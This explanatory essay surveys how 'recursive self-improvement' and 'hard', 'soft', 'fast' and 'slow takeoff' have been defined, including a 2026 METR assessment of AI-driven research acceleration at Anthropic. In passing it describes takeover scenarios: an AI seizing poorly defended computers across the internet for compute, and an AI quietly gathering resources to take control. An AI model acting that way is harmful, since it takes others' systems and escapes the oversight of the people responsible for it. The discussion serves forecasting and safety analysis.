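The strictest use of the term requires AI to do all the work. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set this standard by contrasting today's AI with a future system that could design its own successor autonomously. They wrote that Claude, Anthropic's model, could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment and could work out how to solve a vaguely stated problem, but was much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. The Indian Express uses the same standard, defining recursive self-improvement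 as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention.

Anthropic's leaders have thus used the term in two senses within three months. In June, Favaro and Clark held that recursive self-improvement had not yet happened. In September, Amodei wrote that it had been the main force behind recent advances. They could agree on every fact about Claude and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had begun.

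Full automation is also a poor guide to speed. Suppose that choosing goals takes 5 per cent of the time in AI research and that AI makes everything else instantaneous. Research would go twenty times faster, but it would not be recursive self-improvement in Favaro and Clark's sense, because people would still choose the goals. An AI that took thirty years to design its successor without human help would meet their standard, but it would not speed up research. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research might accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

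### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These definitions had an unusually good test from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when a small METR team examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The team studied internal figures on training, computing power and staffing, as well as employee surveys and the benchmark results of unreleased models. They also interviewed roughly fifteen employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

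The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR put the overall speed-up at about two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure might be from 1.3 to 3.

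Much of this depends on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. METR said that including their scores made its estimate higher than the earlier one of 1.7, which appeared in the documentation for a released model, Haiku 5.5.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

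METR was confident that the current acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it called this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2.

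The employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Humans were still in charge of the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But the researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

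Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

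METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic at the same time, which is some reason to trust its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold in the company's safety policy. According to ETV Bharat, METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

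### Which definitions Anthropic meets

If METR is right, Anthropic's position in October 2026 was as follows:

| What recursive self-improvement requires | Whose sense | Does Anthropic meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes in any way to better AI | Ord | Yes |
| AI assists researchers, and does so more as it improves | Altman ("larval"), Amodei | Yes |
| AI does most of the work | No single author | Undecided |
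| A single program improves its own capacity to improve | Yudkowsky (seed AI) | No evidence that it does |
| A company and its models together improve their capacity to improve | The structural sense, with Yudkowsky's condition | Probably |
| AI designs and builds its successor without people | Favaro and Clark, the Indian Express | No |

The two broadest senses are easy to satisfy, because an AI that made research only 5 per cent faster would still contribute to better AI. So Anthropic would satisfy them even if METR's estimate of the speed-up were far too high.

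METR's figure of 80 per cent is a share of the acceleration, so it does not show that AI does most of the work. If a better microscope lets a biologist finish twice as many experiments, the microscope accounts for all of the speed-up, but the biologist still does the research. To decide whether AI does most of the research at Anthropic, one would need to list the tasks, weight them by importance and record whether AI or a person did each one. The public version of METR's report does not include this analysis.

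Seed AI is harder to judge because the index measures performance at tasks, whereas Yudkowsky's condition concerns the capacity to improve. How fast the index rises is a better guide to that capacity. A company that makes two years of progress in one year has become better at improving its models. If its earlier models made this possible, it has improved its own capacity to improve. This argument depends on METR's judgement that AI is the main cause, and most of the evidence for that judgement is hidden. The argument also applies only to the company as a whole. In 2001 Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that could do this by itself, which Claude cannot.

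### One doubling of speed

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the pace won't necessarily keep rising. Suppose the pace was 1 until October 2025, then either jumped to 2 and stayed there or climbed steadily to 3 over the following year. Either way, that year would contain two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the two histories would never differ by more than three months' worth during it. With an uncertainty of 1.5 to 2.8, the benchmark scores are hardly enough to distinguish the two. But if each trend continued for another year, the first would bring two more years' worth of progress and the second four.

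Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier jump, in April 2024, when the best score on the public version of the index began to rise about 90 per cent faster. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. If those methods were the cause, a new training technique can nearly double the pace of progress without any help from automated AI researchers. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so the later doubling comes on top of most of the earlier jump. Two jumps in eighteen months might look like continuous acceleration on a chart, even if they had unrelated causes.

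The timing of the second jump, around October 2025, raises another doubt. METR thought that factors other than AI probably contributed more to the acceleration late that year. AI became the main cause only later. AI therefore seems to have sustained an acceleration that something else started. Rodriguez argues similarly in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted.

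Anthropic's outside inputs were also growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute was still growing, so the assessment cannot show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining in Cunningham's sense. Anthropic has not tested whether progress would keep accelerating if it froze its computing power and workforce, and such a freeze would put it at a disadvantage against its competitors.

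### How large the help from AI must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a steady doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities is more impressive than it looks. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She reasoned that capabilities improve through both more training compute and better algorithms, and that AI that helps researchers speeds up only the algorithms. If compute provided a third of the old rate of progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If it provided half, they must improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the overall speed-up, Cotra estimated that algorithms were improving two to three times as fast.

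Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that their labour and this experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Under this assumption, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The final step concerns diminishing returns. Suppose that at the old pace research labour had to double every year because good ideas became harder to find. At twice the pace, researchers use up two years' worth of easy ideas in one, so labour has to quadruple every year. If the human workforce still only doubles, the help from AI must also double every year just to keep progress from slowing. Likewise, the chess program's gains stay constant only because its learning method keeps improving. Cotra therefore estimated that labour today would need to increase perhaps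 tenfold, though she called this very uncertain.

She noted that ten is surprisingly close to the twelve that Anthropic's employees reported. The agreement is weak support because METR put little weight on those polls and her result depends heavily on the assumption about experimental compute. Her reasoning shows that one year at double speed would be hard to maintain with a fixed amount of help from AI. But help that grows just fast enough to maintain double speed will not raise it to triple, so her argument doesn't settle whether the acceleration sustains itself.

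### Is full automation near?

Cotra thinks the report points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers have projected. If the speed-up compounds, she wrote, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise thought a naive extrapolation put "full RSI" less than a year away. He was not surprised by METR's findings and thought anyone who was had misjudged the situation beforehand. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

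Mowshowitz's word "full" is useful because it allows that partial recursive self-improvement already exists. Rodriguez was less careful. She described recursive self-improvement as a loop in which a company hands much of its coding and experiments to AI, so that the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work. She said that Anthropic "might be on the cusp of it", but Anthropic already seems to fit her description, unless she meant that each model must arrive sooner than the last. The Indian Express could more consistently treat recursive self-improvement as something that might happen soon, because its definition requires full automation.

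METR saw no convincing evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months, which gives some support to those who expect rapid change. However, its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it said it was not confident in its conclusion. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to pin down, though he noted METR's view that the pace could by default accelerate further.

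It is hard to extrapolate from a doubled pace to full automation because they concern different abilities. The benchmark index measures well-specified tasks, for which somebody has already chosen the goal. Favaro and Clark thought the largest remaining gap was in choosing goals. A model could double its rate of progress on the index every year and still depend on people to decide which experiments were worth running. The "signs of life" bear more directly on whether AI can do without those people, but only METR's brief description of them is public.

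Better measurements may not arrive in time to help. On 20 November, METR published another assessment, this time of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

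## Hard, soft, fast and slow takeoff

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before leaves open how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call this transition a hard, soft, fast or slow takeoff. Many use "hard" to mean "fast" and "soft" to mean "slow". But authors have used the four words to describe different things: the time an AI needs to become superintelligent, the order in which the world economy speeds up, and even how many years remain before anything happens.

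### The earliest documented uses

"Hard takeoff" goes back at least to 16 September 1998, when Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, divided the future into three cases: no singularity (or none that anybody could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He defined neither kind of takeoff, which suggests he expected his readers to know the terms already. Four days earlier, on the same mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, had written that improving human brains would have "a relatively long takeoff time", because people must first invent a technology that then makes people cleverer, a cycle of two stages, whereas an AI that improves itself needs only one. So "takeoff" already referred to the length of the process, but it is uncertain who first called a takeoff "hard".

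Vinge's forecasts give some idea of what he meant. He thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", which would arise from large numbers of small networked devices rather than one machine. He ranked "Metaman" lower. This is the idea that humanity and its machines are merging into a single superorganism, and he expected it to involve a very gentle takeoff. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 conference thought this had happened centuries ago, which would mean the takeoff was soft enough to go unnoticed.

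Robin Hanson, who had organised the discussion to get people to examine Vinge's idea closely, was disappointed. In a reply that Finney and colleagues include, he complained that Vinge's "singularity" meant only that big changes would follow superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would come, but they were not part of the concept. The terms "hard" and "soft" let people describe the speed separately.

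The first clear definition came three years later, in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). In a hard takeoff, it says, a mind goes from "prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence" to superintelligence, or something close to it, in days or hours. In his 2005 slides, Vinge put the limit at perhaps 100 hours, a little over four days, and added that there would be no obvious precursors. A takeoff that lasted a week would count as hard under Yudkowsky's definition but not Vinge's, and so would one that lasted two days but followed a year of unmistakable warnings.

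In March 2008, the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton (2008) reported in *Better word than "singularity"* that people who studied the subject regularly spoke of hard and soft takeoffs.

### Yudkowsky's keyhole

The best-known argument for a hard takeoff appeared on 2 December 2008. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared self-improvement to using the interest on bonds to buy more bonds, which makes an investor's wealth, y, grow exponentially:

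dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt).

An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking reinvests in a similar way, except that several such loops feed into one another. Yudkowsky argued that such a system should either run out of improvements quickly or "go FOOM" (a sound effect, not an acronym). He argued that a soft takeoff would require returns that diminished at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

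Yudkowsky also described ways progress might jump even without a smooth loop. Suppose an AI calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years, then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gains ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the improvements will take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement will also run on the extra computers. He expected another jump when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

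Yudkowsky did not say how many hours or days a hard takeoff would last, and he did not believe that anyone could calculate its course. One commenter replied that somebody who cannot predict the course should not call a soft takeoff unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that these were different problems. An asteroid's path may be hard to calculate, but it is easy to see that the asteroid must pass through a very small region of space to hit the Earth. He considered human timescales a similarly small target, so he thought an AI would probably improve either much too slowly to matter or much too fast for people to follow.

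This is a reasonable argument, but it understates the chance of a takeoff on a human timescale. If every factor of ten between one second and a million years were equally likely, a takeoff would have about a 15 per cent chance of lasting between a month and ten years. There is also a reason to expect a higher chance. The commenter pointed out that people will do all the work of improving the AI until it becomes very capable, and that it will depend on them to make its parts for some time afterwards, so it starts out tied to the human timescale.

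Another reader objected to the equation, in which *m* can take any value. When *m* is 0.02 a year, *y* takes 35 years to double. When *m* is 1, it takes about eight months, and when *m* is 100, two and a half days. The formula doesn't separate a fizzle from an explosion or make the middle value less likely. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on the jumps and the interacting loops, which his simple equation leaves out. His 2013 account, however, allowed for a gradual "intelligence combustion" between the fizzle and the explosion.

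A third commenter thought the textbook condition weakened Yudkowsky's case. If an AI must understand AI theory before its intelligence can explode, people may see the explosion coming for years or decades, and the commenter took "hard takeoff" to mean an explosion without warning. Vinge had also made the lack of warning a condition, but Yudkowsky's definition had never included it.

### How sudden and how local

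Yudkowsky's post was part of a long argument with Hanson that ran through late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and the exchange became a book in 2013. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the argument's standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates.

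Hanson also expected very rapid change, although people remember his debate with Yudkowsky as being about speed. Ten days before "Hard Takeoff", he published *Emulations Go Foom*, which described the scenario he considered most likely. In it, software copies of human brains take over the economy, which then grows far faster than ever before. Hanson expected this growth to be spread across many firms and a huge number of copies, all trading with one another, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a single AI that improved itself and left everyone else behind.

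They were therefore arguing about two questions, how sudden the takeoff would be and how local. "FOOM" in Yudkowsky's sense covers both, since it means a sudden explosion in one place. But in his post he argued mainly for suddenness and left locality until the next day, and his book with Hanson has a separate chapter on locality.

The questions are easy to confuse because suddenness makes locality more likely. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one three months ahead of the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 19 per cent more capable than its rival. If it doubles every week, it doubles thirteen times in three months, and the leader is about eight thousand times more capable. But a sudden takeoff might be widely shared if the leader's methods leaked or if everyone rented the same system. A gradual takeoff might also be local if one company steadily built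 up an unbeatable lead over twenty years.

LessWrong's wiki page *AI Takeoff* defines a hard takeoff as an abrupt, local increase in capability over minutes, days or months. Vinge's favourite scenario in 1998 would not meet this definition because its fine-grained distribution means it was not local, although he called it a "very hard takeoff". The page also notes that people casually use "FOOM" for takeoff in general, so the word can mean either one extreme kind of takeoff or any takeoff.

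### Bostrom's three durations

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He divided the cases this way because people could respond differently in each. In a fast takeoff they would have almost no time to deliberate, while in a slow one governments could pass laws, train experts and correct their mistakes.

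Bostrom's scheme is useful because it classifies a takeoff by how long it lasts, which could be measured if people agreed when AI had reached each level. But it has three classes where earlier authors mostly had two, which makes it hard to translate between them. Vinge's soft takeoff "takes years", so Bostrom would call it moderate. The LessWrong wiki defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades, which covers parts of Bostrom's moderate and slow classes. A takeoff of three weeks falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate classes, but counts as hard under the wiki's definition.

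A slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense could take longer than a human lifetime to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Few people who now say they expect a slow takeoff mean anything that slow.

### Intelligence and visible change

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used endpoints close to Bostrom's but kept the older terms "hard" and "soft". A hard takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and a soft one perhaps many months or years. His main point was that takeoff speed is the rate at which the AI's intelligence rises. He wrote that people mistake it for the rate at which the world around them changes because the word "explosion" makes them picture destruction.

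The two rates could differ. An AI might become superintelligent over a weekend inside a sealed data centre while daily life outside continued as usual. Or AI might stop improving tomorrow, and companies could still spend ten years reorganising around it. That would have enormous effects on people's jobs, but it would not be a takeoff in Sarma's sense.

Sarma argued that if the systems are well designed and share human values, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, because a more intelligent AI would act with more information and skill. In a soft takeoff, clumsier systems would change the world for years before the careful ones arrived.

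Sarma accepted that a soft takeoff might give people a chance to intervene if the first systems had serious flaws. A hard takeoff removes that chance, so the case for preferring one is strongest for someone who is already sure that the design is right. Someone with doubts would want time to test it, even if that meant some clumsiness. Sarma's distinction between intelligence and its effects holds either way.

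### Christiano's four-year doubling

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano defined takeoff speed by the kind of visible change that Sarma had set aside in his note a year earlier. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year interval that ends before any one-year doubling begins. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first.

Output that doubles in T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year. For four years this is about 19 per cent, and for one year it is 100 per cent. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double in the past, based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, and even the slow case looks extraordinary beside them:

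| Doubling time | Growth per year | When | Output after 20 years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.7% | Up to 1860 | 1.15 times |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 1975–1995 | 2 times |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 1960–1975, the fastest on the list | 2.5 times |
| 4 years | 19% | Christiano's slow takeoff | 32 times |
| 1 year | 100% | The doubling that must come later | About a million times |

In a slow takeoff, growth would therefore be about four times as fast as in the best fifteen years on the list. A child born at the start of the four-year doubling would begin school in an economy twice as large as at their birth, and it might double again by the end of their first school year.

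Earlier arguments of this kind had also used economic output as a measure. In the 1998 debate, Hanson calculated that the economy might double every two years if computers came to dominate it, and he was unsure whether even that was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. Twenty years later, a four-year doubling counted as evidence of a slow takeoff.

History offers some support for expecting the slower doubling first. In an article for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for times when output had doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. One possible case coincides with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC. It seems unlikely that output had doubled in the previous 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300, without having doubled over the 1,200 years before them. Kokotajlo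 did not count this case because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and then fallen. Sudden jumps of this kind have therefore been rare. But all of these economies ran on human labour, and the two sides disagree about whether AI would follow the same pattern.

### Why a slow takeoff might come sooner

Christiano thought the disagreement was mostly about the years before anyone built a powerful AGI. He expected weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before one was built. His essay *Takeoff speeds* argued that it is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do it well. With many developers competing, somebody would build and sell the slightly worse AI first, even if it was slower, costlier or less reliable. That AI would be valuable, so economic growth would speed up before the best systems existed.

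People who expect a fast takeoff think that something prevents this. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution gives one possible reason. Human and chimpanzee brains have similar gross anatomy, but only humans built cities, which may mean that a mind becomes vastly more useful once the last few parts are in place. If AI works like this, the version before the last one might be of very little use. Yudkowsky called the evidence "only a light suggestion", since the two lineages had been separate long enough for many small changes to add up.

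If Christiano was right, a slow takeoff could also bring powerful AI sooner, because weaker systems would help with research. Suppose that AGI requires twenty years of research at the human pace. In one world, AI doesn't help until AGI exists, so AGI arrives in year 20, and superintelligence follows a week later. In the other, research goes at the human pace for ten years, at twice that pace for three, and at four times that pace for one. That adds up to the same twenty years of research (10 + 6 + 4), so AGI arrives in year 14. Even if superintelligence takes another two years, it arrives in year 16, four years before the first world has AGI.

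Christiano summed up his position by writing that a slow takeoff seems to mean that "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". Yudkowsky, who worked through the essay passage by passage in 2021, called this phrasing disingenuous. The word "sooner" is ambiguous. Almost by definition, a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense has large effects longer before superintelligence than a fast one does. It has them at an earlier date only if the weaker systems speed up research enough, as in the example. Someone who expects a fast takeoff next year expects a large impact sooner than someone who expects a slow one to start in 2040.

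### Capability and output can separate

World output is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on many things besides AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a takeoff might be slow technologically but fast economically. AI could improve steadily for years while companies hesitated to use it. Economic growth would stay normal until AI was close to superintelligent, then shoot up.

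A simple model shows what the criterion depends on. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output, set at 1, plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, because the total goes from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to 1, which nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

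If AI output grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from an eighth of human output to ten eighths, taking the total from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. In the preceding four years AI had added only about an eighth of human output, so total output had not yet doubled over any four-year period, and the takeoff is fast. In this model, takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than about threefold a year and fast if it grows more, so steady tenfold growth produces a fast takeoff without any jump in capability.

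The model comes from a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. The commenter wrote that he had once given a fast takeoff, by his own output-based definition, a 30 per cent chance, and had since raised this to 40 or 50 per cent, which left him roughly undecided.

The same takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's. This would happen if AI doubled the economy over four years and then went from human level to superintelligence in a day. A takeoff could also be fast by Christiano's definition and slow by Bostrom's if companies made so many cheap copies of a human-level AI that output doubled in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, but nobody built anything smarter for the next fifty years.

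Economic output might not reflect the most important event, an AI taking control. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI could quietly gather resources and do this before it had contributed much to the economy. Astral Codex Ten notes that the measure would still work after that if someone could put a dollar value on what the AIs made for themselves once humanity was gone.

### Raemon's complaint

The word "slow" caused enough confusion that Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, asked people to stop using it. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon (2024) wrote that he had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI was far off. People on the forum normally call this having long "timelines", which AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines as expectations about how much time will pass before important events in AI. Raemon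 thought the mistake was natural because Christiano had both expected a smoother takeoff and held longer timelines. But a takeoff called "slow" because it is smooth might well finish earlier, for the reason Christiano gave.

Raemon expected policymakers to make the same mistake, and offered to bet on it. One commenter was willing to bet that no president would ever use "slow takeoff" in a speech about the course of AI. Raemon replied that this was the wrong test, because the harm would come from an adviser who had read a confused person's report. The commenter did not accept that as a real-world consequence and wanted at least an official report or an executive order. They left the matter there without agreeing on a test.

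The evidence that "slow" had reassured people came from replies to him. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel remembered meeting many people who dismissed Yudkowsky's FOOM as science fiction and recommended Christiano's slow takeoff as the sensible view. He used to remind them that Christiano had compared it to the industrial revolution, but a hundred times faster. That would take a year and a half if the industrial revolution lasted 150 years. Another commenter thought Christiano had expected something more like five to ten years. Either figure would be moderate by Bostrom's standards, and both are faster than the word "slow" suggests.

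These are recollections from a single forum, and nobody has surveyed how people outside it understand the term. The reassuring impression might come from explanations like the one in the textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, which says that a slow takeoff gives people time to adjust their safety measures and coordinate before AI becomes much more powerful. That is true of a takeoff that lasts decades, but if the economy were growing by 19 per cent a year, parliaments would have only four years to do what they have often failed to do in twenty.

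### "Fast" as slope

One commenter disagreed that Raemon had found a problem with the words, and thought the steeper curve on his graph of possible takeoffs was obviously the faster one, whenever it began. Someone who flies from Los Angeles to New York on Friday travels faster than someone who sets out by car on Monday, even if the driver gets there first. On this reading, "fast" refers to the slope of the curve, and Raemon had confused speed with date of arrival.

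Raemon answered that it depends on the question. If a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, it would be very odd to reply that the slowest flight lands at two o'clock and the fastest at five. Most conversations about AI begin with someone asking how soon it will come, so listeners hear "fast" as "soon". The commenter granted this and came to think the terminology was bad, but still saw proper uses for the other sense. Someone taking an ice-cream cake to a party, for instance, cares how long the cake spends on the road.

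Another difficulty with the slope reading is that a smooth takeoff can still be short. Another commenter cared most about the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the world and the first that is far better than people at everything. He imagined that the first required 3 × 10³³ computer operations to train and the second 10³⁴, about three times as many. Progress could then be perfectly smooth, and the two systems might still arrive only a year apart. If the computing power for either was decades away, this would be a smooth, short takeoff with long timelines.

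Others disliked having only two words. One pointed out that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years and others if it lasts more than six months. People also measure from different starting points, such as when AI doubles the speed of AI research or when it multiplies it by ten. Matthew Barnett, Tom Davidson and the AI Futures Project have each tried to be more exact. A commenter preferred to give separate numbers for the years until AI transforms the world, then until it fully matches humans, then until it surpasses them. His were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, counted from the middle of 2024, and a friend's were 4, 2 and 0.1. The friend expected superintelligence about three years later than he did, but thought the last step would take five weeks instead of six months. Bostrom would have said the friend believed in the faster takeoff, while Raemon's younger self would have said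 the commenter did.

Hanson's side of the old debate suggests another meaning of takeoff speed. According to one reply, he had cared about how fast AI improves compared with people. That depends partly on whether people can learn from AI systems and use them as tools. If they can, they may be able to follow even a short explosion, but otherwise a takeoff of several years might still be too fast for them.

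### The same labels side by side

The endpoints and the yardstick have changed along with the authors:

| Label | Author | Starts at | Ends at | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Prehuman or human-equivalent mind | Strong transhumanity or superintelligence | Days or hours |
| Hard | Vinge, 2005 | Start of the singularity, not tied to a level | End of the transition | Perhaps under 100 hours, without obvious precursors |
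| Hard | Sarma, 2017 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes, hours or days of rising intelligence |
| Hard | LessWrong | A threshold, often human level | Superintelligence able to control the fate of civilisation | Minutes, days or months, and local |
| Soft | Vinge, 2005 | Debatable | Debatable | Years |
| Soft | Sarma, 2017 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Perhaps many months or years |
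| Soft | LessWrong | A threshold, often human level | Superintelligence able to control the fate of civilisation | Years or decades |
| Fast | Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes, hours or days |
| Fast | Christiano, 2018 | No level of capability | First one-year doubling of world output | No complete four-year doubling beforehand |
| Slow | Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Decades or centuries |
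| Slow | Christiano, 2018 | No level of capability | First one-year doubling of world output | A complete four-year doubling beforehand |
| Slow | Raemon, before he learned the technical sense | Today | Powerful AI | Many years |

Suppose weaker AI systems double world output between 2028 and 2032. A single company then builds an AI as capable as a person, and nine months later this AI becomes superintelligent, shortly before output first doubles within a single year. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, Bostrom a moderate one and Sarma a soft one. By LessWrong's definition it would be hard, because it took months and happened in one place. By Yudkowsky's 2001 definition it would be more than eight months too long to be hard. Vinge's slides include no term for it, since nine months is too long to be hard and too short to be soft.

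## Distinctions that hold when the words are removed

The writers in that example could agree on every date and still label the takeoff differently, which is a disagreement about words. But they also disagree about questions that new vocabulary would not settle, such as whether one company will leave all the others behind. One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to stop using the disputed words and see what is left to argue about.

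### A test for distinctions

A distinction is robust if it meets three conditions:

1. People can state it without "singularity", "explosion", "takeoff" or the other disputed words.
2. Its two sides can come apart. There must be a coherent case in which the answer changes while everything else stays the same.
3. The answer changes what somebody should expect or do.

Some familiar distinctions disappear or stop mattering when the words are removed. People who agree on who writes the code and who chooses the experiments have no factual disagreement left about whether a company and its models together form a "self". Writers who treat "FOOM" and "hard takeoff" as synonyms are using two names for the same events. Two growth curves, only one of which is heading for infinity, might match exactly until a physical limit stops them both. They would still differ mathematically, but nobody would need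 to act differently because of it.

### From a dozen definitions to six questions

In 2020 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, complained that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. He collected about a dozen definitions. One of them, "no takeoff", was his own term for the belief that economic growth will never become very high, perhaps never above 30 per cent in a year. A person could hold this belief and still expect superintelligent computers.

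A summary written for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, reduced Barnett's list to three axes: whether one project far outpaces the rest, how much clock time passes between human-level AI and superintelligence, and how far world output departs from its past trend. The third axis combines two things, because it treats a break in the output trend as a sign of discontinuity, and AI can improve smoothly while output jumps. Separating them gives four questions. Two more come from the disputes over self-improvement and timelines, which makes six:

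- What drives progress: people, more computing power, or AI itself?
- Does capability jump or rise continuously?
- How long does it take to get from one named milestone to another?
- Does one project lead, or do several advance together?
- On what date does the process start?
- How soon does the wider world change?

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, takes a similar approach. It sorts five scenarios by four yes-or-no questions:

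| Scenario | Big changes before AI reaches the critical level? | Intelligence explosion? | Does one project suddenly have far better AI than everyone else combined? | Can one project get massively ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo's scenarios | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson's slow takeoff | Yes | No? | No | No |
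| Eric Drexler's AI services | Yes | No? | No | No? |

Christiano and Yudkowsky have the same answer in the second column, although people often treat them as opposites. Rice quotes Christiano as writing that an intelligence explosion "seems very likely to me". Two of the three question marks are also in that column, the only one whose heading uses a disputed term. Drexler expects many specialised AI services to improve one another without any single system improving itself, and whether that is an explosion depends on the definition. His answer would be clear if the column were about who does the research.

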